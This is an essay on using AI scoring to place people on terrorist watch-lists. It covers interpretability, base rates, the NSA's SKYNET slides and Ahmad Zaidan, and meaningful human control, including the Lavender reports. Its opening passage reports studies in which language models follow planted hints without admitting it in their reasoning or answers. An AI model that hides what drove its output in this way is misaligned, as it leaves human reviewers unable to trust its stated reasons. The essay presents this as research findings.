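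Newer models write much longer chains of thought, and researchers have repeated the hint test on them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 models and 10,506 cases in which a model followed a planted hint. In 11.8 per cent of cases, neither the chain of thought nor the answer mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint in more than half of the cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap, with models acknowledging the hint in roughly 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of answers.

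In a watch-list file, the hint could be a line noting that another country already lists Lenz. The model might rely on that line but write a page about his payments. If the analyst copies only the final text into the nomination, the reviewer loses the best chance of noticing the line's influence. Keeping the chain of thought would help, but it would not catch every case, and the tests cover only influences that researchers planted and knew to look for.

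How far to trust the written steps also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found such steps more likely to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer right. A model probably needs written steps to trace a payment through six companies. It may not need them to produce a general assessment that Lenz looks suspicious, and the steps could then have little to do with how it reached that assessment. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

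A reviewer can test the model's stated reasons directly. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes the input factors a model named as decisive and runs the model again. If the model named Lenz's payments as decisive, the reviewer can delete them from the file. An unchanged verdict would suggest that they were not decisive. Developers can also use this kind of test in training to make the written reasons more faithful.

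### The case for models people can follow

Rudin thinks agencies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell whether it is wrong for Lenz.

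Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well may misdescribe how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A reviewer could likewise read in a watch-list explanation that Lenz's nationality raised his score when the model had used only his routes.

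Rudin also objects that an opaque score is hard to adjust for outside information. Suppose the analyst learns that Lenz's employer orders all his trips to Beirut. With the points card, the analyst can see that this is not included and can discount the point for late tickets. With a score of 0.93 from an opaque model, the analyst cannot tell how far to lower it, or whether the model already accounts for the employer. Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype one per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

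The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, write that deep networks tend to outperform more inspectable methods, and worry that strict rules would keep deep networks out of the fields that could gain most. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Travel and payment records resemble that data, but intercepted messages and photographs do not. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that interpretability is harder to define for them.

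Agencies also object that people will game a model they understand. Rudin responds that a well-designed system is hard to game, because someone who improves their credit score should also become a better borrower. This is less convincing for watch-lists, because a bomber who learns to book early is just as dangerous as before. An agency would therefore have a reason to keep even a simple points card secret. Switching to one would still help the analyst, the TSC reviewer and any judge allowed to see it, but it would do little for Lenz.

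Rudin proposes two regulations. The stronger would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which seems a modest requirement for a supplier of passenger-screening software.

### Is human judgement any clearer?

Zerilli and colleagues object that critics hold software to a standard no human meets. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide in the first few seconds because the applicant is wearing a good suit, then cite the applicant's income. Judges give reasons, but a judge who finds a witness believable can seldom fully explain why, and appeal courts rarely interfere. They argue that if people accept ordinary reasons from officials without asking how their brains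 work, they should accept ordinary reasons from software too, and that a list of the main factors and their weights would be enough.

The philosopher Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and few people think they should have waited. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, London holds that accuracy, supported by evidence, matters more than explanation. *Lost in digitalization*, a recent paper on medical AI, calls such reasoning the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

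London's argument depends on testing, and watch-list entries are much harder to test than drugs. Researchers can give a drug to half the patients and count how many recover. An agency that lists Lenz will rarely find out whether it was right, because if he never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless or the listing may have stopped him. Test results for models are also less likely to hold in a new setting than results for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* raises this objection, pointing out that a model's performance can fall sharply even in another hospital in the same city. The change of setting would be greater for a model trained on jihadists' travel before 2025 when officials began using it to look for cartel paymasters.

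*“Just” accuracy?* argues, in reply to London, that fair procedure requires an explanation as well as an accurate result when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources. Lenz seems to have at least as good a claim to an explanation, since being listed burdens him for the sake of other people's safety.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people and machines should meet the same standard. This argument is harder to dismiss, but it supports the score less than it first appears to. Watch-lists already have a standard, reasonable suspicion, which rules out hunches. If an analyst may not list Lenz on a feeling that he resembles a terrorist, the same standard rules out listing him on an unexplained score for that resemblance.

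A list of factors and weights does not by itself turn the score into articulable facts, because it describes the model and not Lenz. When the analyst writes that a foreign service reported a payment to a man who buys bomb parts, a reviewer can check whether the payment took place and whether it supports suspicion, even if the analyst's real motive was dislike of Lenz's surname. The statement "Payments to Beirut raised the score by 0.49" can be true even if the payments were for shipping containers. Someone still has to argue that the payments are suspicious, and if that argument succeeds, it supports the nomination without the 0.49.

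Other philosophers defend a stricter standard for machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system in the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor, and when the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. Explaining this in terms of ordinary reasons, by saying the system "believed" the plane was climbing, would not have told an engineer what to fix. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people are more responsible for software's decisions than for other people's, because they choose how to build the software. This is a strong argument for giving an agency's engineers full access to the model, but it does less to show what Lenz should receive.

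Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that they are opaque in stable and similar ways, whereas AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly. Supervisors have long experience of analysts who are tired, prejudiced or afraid of missing an attack, but much less of a model that treats a seat number as a warning sign. A reviewer's instinct for weak reasoning may therefore fail with a machine, although Hill offers no measurements and human prejudice can also stay hidden for years.

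### Questioning a nominator

Zerilli and colleagues concede that people who decide in groups have one advantage, because members have to defend their views when others challenge them. The steps of a nomination let reviewers challenge an analyst in the same way. A TSC reviewer can ask where each claim about Lenz came from, and whether the source reported it or the analyst inferred it. The reviewer can also bring up something that is not in the file, such as an invoice for the shipping container, and ask whether the suspicion would still be justified. The analyst may have to admit that they never looked for an invoice. A judge could require these answers under oath, and the analyst would risk punishment for lying.

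A model that produces only a score provides no explanation of how it reached that score. A language model can generate a fluent reply to any question about its assessment, but the reply is new text and may not match what drove the assessment. The threat of a perjury charge also does not make the reply more reliable.

In one respect, though, a model is easier to examine than a person. An investigator who suspects that Lenz's birthplace drove the result can change only the birthplace and run the model again, as often as necessary. The analyst cannot forget where Lenz was born and judge him afresh. An investigator who can get access to the model may therefore find a hidden prejudice in it much faster than in the analyst.

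A reviewer can learn from the analyst only what the analyst knows. If the nomination rests on the payments, the reviewer can keep asking about them until the facts support the suspicion or the analyst has no more to give. But if it rests on the 0.93 score, the analyst may be no more able than Lenz to explain why the score was so high.

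## What a score shows about one person

Even if the agency could explain Lenz's score of 0.93 completely, the analyst would still need to know what share of the people who score that high are terrorists. That depends partly on the model's accuracy and even more on how rare terrorists are among the people it scores.

### Why most flags are wrong

In an invented case, 100 million people travel in a year and 100 of them are plotting an attack. A model flags 90 per cent of the plotters, which is 90 people, and only 0.1 per cent of the other 99,999,900 travellers, which is about 100,000 people. Those 100,000 are false positives, people flagged who do not have the property the model is meant to detect. Only about 1 in 1,100 of the people flagged is a plotter.

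A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as 99.9 per cent accurate, since it classifies that share of travellers correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would score even higher, because it would misclassify only the 100 plotters.

A flag from this model is still strong evidence in one sense, because a plotter is 900 times as likely to receive one as an innocent traveller (90 per cent against 0.1 per cent). A flag therefore raises the chance that someone is a plotter from one in a million to about 900 in a million. The chance stays small because the base rate, here the share of travellers who are plotters, is so low.

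The same model's flags would be right far more often in a group with a higher base rate. If investigators had already narrowed the search to 10,000 people, including all 100 plotters, the model would flag 90 plotters and about 10 others, so about nine in ten flags would be right. This estimate is optimistic, because innocent people who attract investigators probably resemble plotters more than the average traveller does.

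Even if a person checks each flag, which is the usual answer, most of the remaining flags can still be wrong. Suppose a reviewer of the 100,090 flagged travellers clears 99 per cent of the innocent ones and never clears a plotter. About 1,000 innocent people and 90 plotters remain, so only 8 per cent of the remaining flags are right. For half of them to be right, the reviewer would have to clear 99.91 per cent of the innocent people, still without clearing a plotter.

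The agency could also raise the score needed for a flag from 0.80 to 0.95. That would spare Lenz and many other innocent people, but the agency would probably miss more plotters.

### SKYNET's search for couriers

The best-documented attempt to find terrorists this way is SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of slides about it, and The Intercept published them in May 2015.

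The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes an experiment to find phones whose users behaved like couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The researchers started with a handful of phones that they believed such couriers used, then searched metadata for other phones whose users behaved similarly. Metadata records such things as when and where a phone connects, but not what anyone says. The search covered about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person may have several identifiers, so 55 million is not the number of people covered.

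The companion slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), trace the call records to major Pakistani telecom companies. They list the behaviour that interested analysts, including regular trips between certain cities, overnight stays, airport visits, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls. Some searches also looked for people one or two contacts away from a suspect. The courier experiment looked only for behaviour similar to that of known couriers, rather than following contacts, so a phone could score highly without any recorded link to a known courier.

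The researchers turned each phone's records into up to 80 measurements. In their first method, they averaged the known couriers' measurements and looked for phones close to that average. Their second method was a random forest, which combines the classifications of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a phone by applying a series of tests to its measurements.

The testers tried these methods on seven known courier phones. They trained the program on six and checked how well it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. They repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. They then measured how many ordinary phones the program would flag if they set the cut-off so that it missed half of the couriers.

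| Method | Ordinary phones flagged | The same rate applied to 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 on average |
| Closeness to the average courier, all measurements | 20% | 11 million | Not reported |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest trained on known couriers and phones from earlier reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

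If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the last method would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other phones, so despite its low error rate only about 1 flag in 90 would be right. With the 0.18 per cent rate, it would be about 1 in 2,000. The researchers concentrated on the 500 highest-scoring phones and did not propose to treat every phone above these cut-offs as a courier's. The slides do not show how many of those 500 belonged to couriers.

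The rates are also uncertain. With only seven phones to find, one more success or failure would change the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The NSA already knew about all seven, so the test could not measure how well the program would find couriers who behaved differently.

The researchers also checked how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. They found 21, about 33 times as many as chance would produce, which they described as "leading us to believe that we're on the right track". This is evidence that the program found a pattern that mattered to the agency. But it shows agreement with the NSA's earlier choices of whom to monitor, and those choices may have been wrong. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only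 as a "Sikh Extremist". Not all of these people would have been couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide identifies Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. The slide does not show that he had the highest score of all, though people often retell it that way.

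Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes of his messages for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either organisation. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him a first-class reporter and pointed out that anyone who covered al-Qaeda closely would look suspicious by this measure. Zaidan may well have travelled like a courier, as the program's output indicated, but a reporter who meets militants in one city and works in another would do so too, and phone records do not show why someone made a trip.

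Zaidan is a poor example of a machine-generated entry because officials seem to have had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The slide shows his number in TIDE, the classified database that feeds the Terrorist Watchlist. Officials could have taken the file and his high score as confirming each other, even if both reflected his reporting. The slides contain no evidence for either label.

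Zaidan's later career bears on the Muslim Brotherhood label. In August 2025 he became media adviser to Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa. Jordan Daily reported that analysts had seen the appointment as a sign of better relations with the Brotherhood, "or at least with one of its former figures", although Zaidan soon urged the Syrian Brotherhood to dissolve itself. He still held the post a year later, when he visited the state news agency (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*). If he did once belong to the Brotherhood, that label may have been partly right, but it would not make him a member of al-Qaeda or a courier.

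### What happened after the scoring

The slides do not show what the NSA did with SKYNET's results. A companion slide assigns a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserved priority, but it does not specify what evidence that person needed or what could happen as a result of the decision. The slides also do not record whether anyone investigated the high-scoring phones that the NSA was not yet monitoring and confirmed the suspicion or cleared the users. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about this.

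The published SKYNET slides report preliminary results from an experiment and do not mention any strike or watch-list nomination. Some writers have nevertheless stated that the United States used SKYNET to choose targets for drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing SKYNET.

Zaidan's lawsuit failed because of this gap. In March 2017 he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the government, claiming it had put them on its "Kill List". This is a colloquial name for the people the government considers lawful targets for killing or capture under Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*.

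In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018 for lack of standing, and he did not appeal. Standing requires a person who sues to have suffered, or be about to suffer, a real injury. The judge let Zaidan rely on the leaked document, over the government's objection, and assumed that SKYNET had named him as a potential terrorist. But Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked, and the judge called it "mere speculation" to infer from the score that he was on the Kill List.

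Kareem's case lasted longer because he alleged that five strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. The judge found this enough for standing, but dismissed the case in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Henderson (2021), writing for the appeals court, ordered dismissal on a different ground, that many forces were bombing those parts of Syria and Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes or that they were aimed at him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021 without giving a reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021).

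No court therefore considered whether SKYNET's score was any good. Zaidan had challenged only the Kill List, and the judge noted that he had not challenged his place on a list of potential terrorists. A leak had shown him more of the government's reasoning than almost any listed person will see, but it was still not enough to get his case heard.

### Can a model measure terrorism?

The philosopher Adrian Yee argues that models built to identify terrorists have problems that lower error rates would not solve. Yee's three objections are each named after a test that social scientists apply to their measurements. Two of the names include the word "construct", which means a theoretical category, such as intelligence or terrorism, that researchers use to explain what they observe.

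The objection from construct legitimacy is that terrorism may be too disputed a category for a model to use. Governments define it differently, and so do agencies within one government. One review of more than 100 definitions found that they shared, at most, the production of violence. Whether an act counts also depends on a judgement about its legitimacy, which data cannot settle. Analysts can argue about a borderline case, but someone must label it in advance for a model, and the label does not show that the case was open to argument.

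A model has criterion validity if its results agree with those of measures that researchers already accept. Yee compares two studies that used similar satellite data, one reporting 95 per cent accuracy and the other a false positive rate as high as 21 per cent. The comparison is weak because the first model predicted what weapon attackers would use and the second predicted where they would strike. Yee's stronger evidence is that nobody knows who was responsible for nearly half of the attacks that a widely used global database recorded between 2002 and 2019. Researchers can therefore train a model only on identified attackers, who may differ from the rest.

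The third test, construct validity, is whether a model measures the category it is supposed to measure, and continues to do so. In the 1790s, "terrorism" meant violence by the French revolutionary government, so a model trained on cases from that period would miss most of what people now call terrorism. The meaning can also change much faster. Zaidan interviewed al-Sharaa, who later became Syria's president, when he led an al-Qaeda affiliate under the name Abu Mohammad al-Jolani. Phone contact with him would have been a warning sign then, but is now part of an adviser's job. The cartel designations of 2025, by contrast, widened the category.

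Yee concludes that agencies should at most use models to recognise particular people whom they already have good grounds to call terrorists, for example by finding a known man's face in a video, and not to pick out unknown members of a general class of "terrorists".

Yee's first objection has much less force against a model with a narrower target. SKYNET's researchers did not need a general definition of terrorism, because they were looking for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, and a person either does that or does not. But fewer people fit a narrower target, which makes the base-rate problem worse and leaves fewer examples to learn from (the NSA had seven).

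### Learning from earlier listings

SKYNET's researchers dealt with the shortage by searching earlier intelligence reports for the word "courier". They took the mobile phones mentioned in those reports and added the ones with "interesting" travel patterns to the training examples. The false alarm rate then fell from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent. Some of the improvement may be real, since more examples usually help. But nobody had confirmed that all the added phones belonged to couriers, and analysts had selected them partly for the kind of travel the program was meant to detect.

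An agency with a large watch-list faces a similar temptation to train a model on it, because the list offers over a million ready-made examples. The model would learn what gets people listed, which is not the same as what makes them terrorists. If the agency left in the relatives listed under the watch-list exceptions, the model could learn to treat having a listed brother as a sign of terrorism. It would then give high scores to the innocent brothers of other listed people, and an analyst might nominate some of them without knowing that the pattern came from the exceptions.

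Testing the model against the same list it learned from would hide the officials' mistakes. Flagging an innocent man whom they had listed would count as a success, and flagging a plotter whom they had missed would count as a false positive. The model would seem to improve as it copied their errors more closely. Each new listing could then become a training example for the next version, as critics feared with the DHS passenger-screening software.

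Removing Lenz's wrong entry from the list does not undo this, because the model has already learned from his record. It may keep giving high scores to other freight agents until the agency retrains it without that record.

An agency could train its model only on people convicted in court. That would remove many doubtful examples, but it would leave far fewer to train on, and convictions also depend on whom the police investigated. The agency could instead investigate some travellers at random, to learn about people whom the model and earlier officials ignored. This would help to measure false positives but would hardly ever find a missed plotter. If one traveller in a million is a plotter, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one.

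### Can a score amount to reasonable suspicion?

Even if an agency's model had none of these faults, some lawyers and philosophers would argue that a statistic about a group can never justify suspicion of one of its members. In a typical puzzle, 100 workers, including Lenz, leave a warehouse. A camera shows that 90 of them are carrying stolen goods but does not show their faces. The chance that Lenz is a thief is 90 per cent, yet most people would refuse to convict him on this evidence, because the same evidence applies equally to the ten honest workers. Many would be more willing to convict if a witness recognised him, even if such witnesses were right only 80 per cent of the time.

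One explanation is that the witness's testimony depends on what Lenz did. If he had left empty-handed, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the camera footage would have been almost the same. A resemblance score seems more like the camera footage. Even if Lenz is an honest freight agent, he pays firms in Beirut and books his tickets late, so the model gives him 0.93.

The opposing view is that all evidence is statistical. People trust a witness because witnesses are usually right, and an analyst trusts a foreign service's report because its earlier reports were reliable. A payment to a bomb-maker looks suspicious only because innocent people seldom make one. If an analyst may rely on a source that is right four times in five, it seems arbitrary to reject a model with the same record. The score is also based on Lenz's own payments and journeys, so it is not simply a fact about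 a group he belongs to.

This reply is right that a score can be evidence. How much it proves about Lenz depends on how often the model flags innocent people like him, and the average for all travellers can be very misleading. Suppose the model flags 0.1 per cent of innocent travellers overall but 20 per cent of honest freight agents who work with Beirut. A plotter is then 900 times as likely as the average innocent traveller to be flagged, but only 4.5 times as likely as an honest agent. If plotters are as rare among these agents as among other travellers, the flag raises the chance that Lenz is a plotter from one in a million to less than five in a million.

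For mass screening, the two views lead to the same result. A chance of 1 in 1,100 might justify a second look at someone's luggage, but it is very hard to call that reasonable suspicion of terrorism, even though the standard does not name a percentage. The views differ when investigators have already narrowed down the group and nine in ten of the model's flags within it are right. Someone who thinks all evidence is statistical could then accept a listing on the score alone, while someone who thinks group statistics are never enough would still demand a fact that distinguishes Lenz from the one in ten flagged people whom the model got wrong. The American standard seems closer to this second position, since it requires articulable information.

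It also tells officials to consider all the circumstances together, which allows a score to add to other evidence. Suppose a foreign service reports that Lenz paid a bomb-maker, and a plotter is 1,000 times as likely as an innocent traveller to be the subject of such a report. Added to an ordinary flag, the report would raise the chance that he is a plotter from 1 in 1,100 to nearly 1 in 2. But this calculation holds only if the report is independent of the score. If the foreign service suspected Lenz because its own model had flagged the same flights and payments, the analyst would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

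## Meaningful human control over an entry

A person at the TSC makes the final decision on every nomination, so the government could truthfully say that no machine puts anyone on the Terrorist Watchlist. This would reassure Lenz only if that person could notice a bad nomination and reject it. Lenz would want what is usually called meaningful human control, which means that the outcome responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood the system.

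### An idea from the debate on weapons

The term "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, responded to the UK government's promise that its weapons would always remain under human control. The Ministry of Defence had also written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some of a weapon's mission parameters, so almost any weapon could satisfy a promise of "human control" alone.

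Article 36 therefore wanted the operator and planners of each individual attack to have adequate information, including why anyone or anything has suggested a particular target. It also wanted a person to start each attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must, at a minimum, be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's instruction.

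The demand for information applies equally to a watch-list entry, even though an entry does not kill anyone and officials can remove it. A reviewer who can learn only that Lenz scored 0.93 does not know why the software suggested him. Article 36 left open how much information would be adequate and what a person must be able to do with it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it is their own and would have responded to strong reasons to act differently. A person whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while a stranger needs help lacks this control because they see the reason to go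 out but cannot act on it. A person under subliminal persuasion also lacks it because they act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software as part of the process by which people decide, and derive two necessary conditions for control over the whole system of people and machines.

The tracking condition requires the system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate a person from the effects. The system must also respond to the facts on which those reasons depend. One tests this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. In one example, a program distinguishes photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but does so by looking for snow in the background. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf, so it does not track the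 difference between the animals.

In Lenz's case, the process meets the condition only if it would have left him off the list had he been an honest freight agent with the same payments and late tickets. Otherwise it fails, even if he is guilty. A probabilistic model can still meet the condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it needs to be for the purpose.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This person need not be present when the system acts. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but the accident traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

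### In the loop, but not in control

A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot continue without them. A clerk who has to click "approve" on each of 400 nominations an hour is in the loop and receives information about every nomination, but has nine seconds for each and may influence none of them. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers who offer a human in the loop as reassurance, and argues that people increasingly confuse a loop that carries information with a process of control.

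A power of veto is better, but the reviewer needs a way to tell when to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe systems that steer aircraft away from each other in an emergency. Pilots normally defer to these systems but have rules for when to override them, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden the system in that aircraft. A TSC reviewer with a "reject" button and only a score has no comparable sign that something is wrong. And although a veto lets the reviewer keep Lenz off the list, it does not let them add a plotter whom the model scored too low for anyone to nominate.

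A rule can give someone formal legal authority to decide on an entry without giving them the knowledge or time to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack real control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. An engineer with no authority over the list may still greatly influence it by choosing the examples the model learns from.

### Does opacity defeat control?

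The argument that nobody can control a decision based on an opaque model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To control a decision, an official must be able to respond to the reasons for and against it.
2. An official cannot learn those reasons from an opaque model.
3. Therefore, an official who relies on an opaque model does not control the decision.

The first premise is stricter than the tracking condition, because it requires the official to respond to the reasons, while tracking requires only that the whole system respond to them. The premise is too strong as a general claim about machines. An airport guard relies on a metal detector without knowing how its circuits work, and this seems harmless because engineers have tested the detector on known objects and the guard can open the bag. A defender of the model could make the same argument for Lenz's score, but a watch-list agency would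 have difficulty supporting it, since it seldom learns whether a score was right.

The second premise conflates what caused the model to produce 0.93 with what would justify listing Lenz. Opacity hides the causes of the score, but any justification would consist of facts about Lenz, which may be in his file. Philosophers who work on tracking draw a related distinction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports their argument that a system must respond to reasons that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever moves the person in charge.

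An official can try to judge the evidence independently of the score. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security service whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer watches the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and takes no further action. The officer has corrected the mistake without knowing why the software made it.

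This works because a weapon is visible on video and the officer knows what one looks like. Suppose Lenz's file contains a foreign service's report that he paid for detonators. The reviewer can assess the report, ignore the score and keep control of the decision. Now suppose the file contains only the data the model received, which are his payments to the shipping firm in Beirut and his late tickets. The reviewer can read every line and find nothing suspicious, because the high score came from the combination.

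A reviewer who approves nominations like this is accepting the score on trust. But rejecting them all would make the model useless in the cases where it might find something people miss, which is a main reason for buying it.

The conclusion also depends on what "relies on" means. An entry does not rely on a score that merely prompted the search for better evidence. The argument is sound for a narrower group of cases, in which the score is a necessary part of the grounds for listing someone and nobody can check either the suspicion or the model's record with similar people. The argument would apply equally to an unexplained warning from a secret human source, so such warnings also require care, though a reviewer can at least question the service that passed one on.

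### The analyst, the threshold and the boarding pass

A TSC analyst who approves a nomination has the best chance of meeting both conditions. Adding the invoice for the shipping container to Lenz's file would test tracking. If the analyst would notice the invoice, see that it explains the payments and reject the nomination, the decision responds to the right kind of reason. If the analyst would approve any file with a score above 0.90, the invoice makes no difference and the decision fails the tracking condition. Tracing also requires the analyst to know that a model contributed and roughly where it goes wrong. An analyst who mistakes a foreign service's model output for an agent's report does not know this and will ask the service the wrong questions.

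The official who sets the threshold at 0.80 may understand the model far better. This official can weigh missed plotters against wrongly flagged travellers and affect thousands of people by changing one number. But the official is making a decision about a population and never considers Lenz. The official may also change the threshold for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. If the agency lowers it to 0.75 in a quiet week to keep its investigators busy, a traveller with a score of 0.76 comes under investigation, though nothing about the traveller has changed.

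The official may also regard the threshold as a technical setting and assume that analysts will catch any mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure with weapons. The programmers know the weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but the condition fails because no single person has all of it. Watch-list analysts could likewise assume that the threshold has already kept out the errors the official expects them to find.

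An airline agent is the person who stops Lenz from flying. Suppose the agent's screen shows that the airline may not give him a boarding pass. The agent actively refuses him one and faces his anger, but does not know why he is on the No Fly List or whether a model was involved, and has no power to let him board. The agent might notice that the airline has entered the wrong date of birth and ask for a new check, but otherwise adds nothing to human control over the entry. The entry may still be under human control, because tracing can lead to someone further up the chain, but an agency could not cite the agent as evidence of this.

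### Lavender

The best-known account of people approving a model's choices in seconds comes from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting. According to them, the Lavender program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

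The officers told Abraham that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and judged about 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt the results without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer, B., recalled spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant to make sure the target was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

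The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement that The Washington Times (2024) reported the day the investigation appeared, they denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. They called the software "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

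One piece of Abraham's evidence is hard to reconcile with the denial of prediction. He obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. But the commander was discussing a 2021 operation, and he stressed that people made the decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the army's systems.

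Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, finds the two accounts partly consistent and says the issue is what happens after the machine's initial screening. An army can have a directive that requires independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. The argument has continued over *NAZA*, a 2026 film based on the testimony of 24 Israeli intelligence officers, according to NAZA Documentary (2026). In *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, an opinion article defending the army, Grobman (2026) objects that the film shows only part of the chain and that intelligence was an input to decisions, not the decision itself. That may be true of the chain as a whole, but it does not establish how carefully anyone examined the input.

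If the officers are right, their check added very little control. It could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, which the army assumed was an error, but not that a man was a civilian. At an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, and the check would have cleared only the women among them. The true rate may have been higher, since B. also described lowering the threshold on days when targets ran short, which brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample from one threshold does not establish the error rate at a lower one.

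The 20 seconds matter less than what the officer could learn in them. An officer can see in that time that a man on video is unarmed, but could not tell whether a rating was right by looking at it for an hour. B. defended the method by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger are real dangers in targeting, and a model has neither. But his argument is about which method makes fewer mistakes, and making fewer mistakes does not give anyone control over a particular decision.

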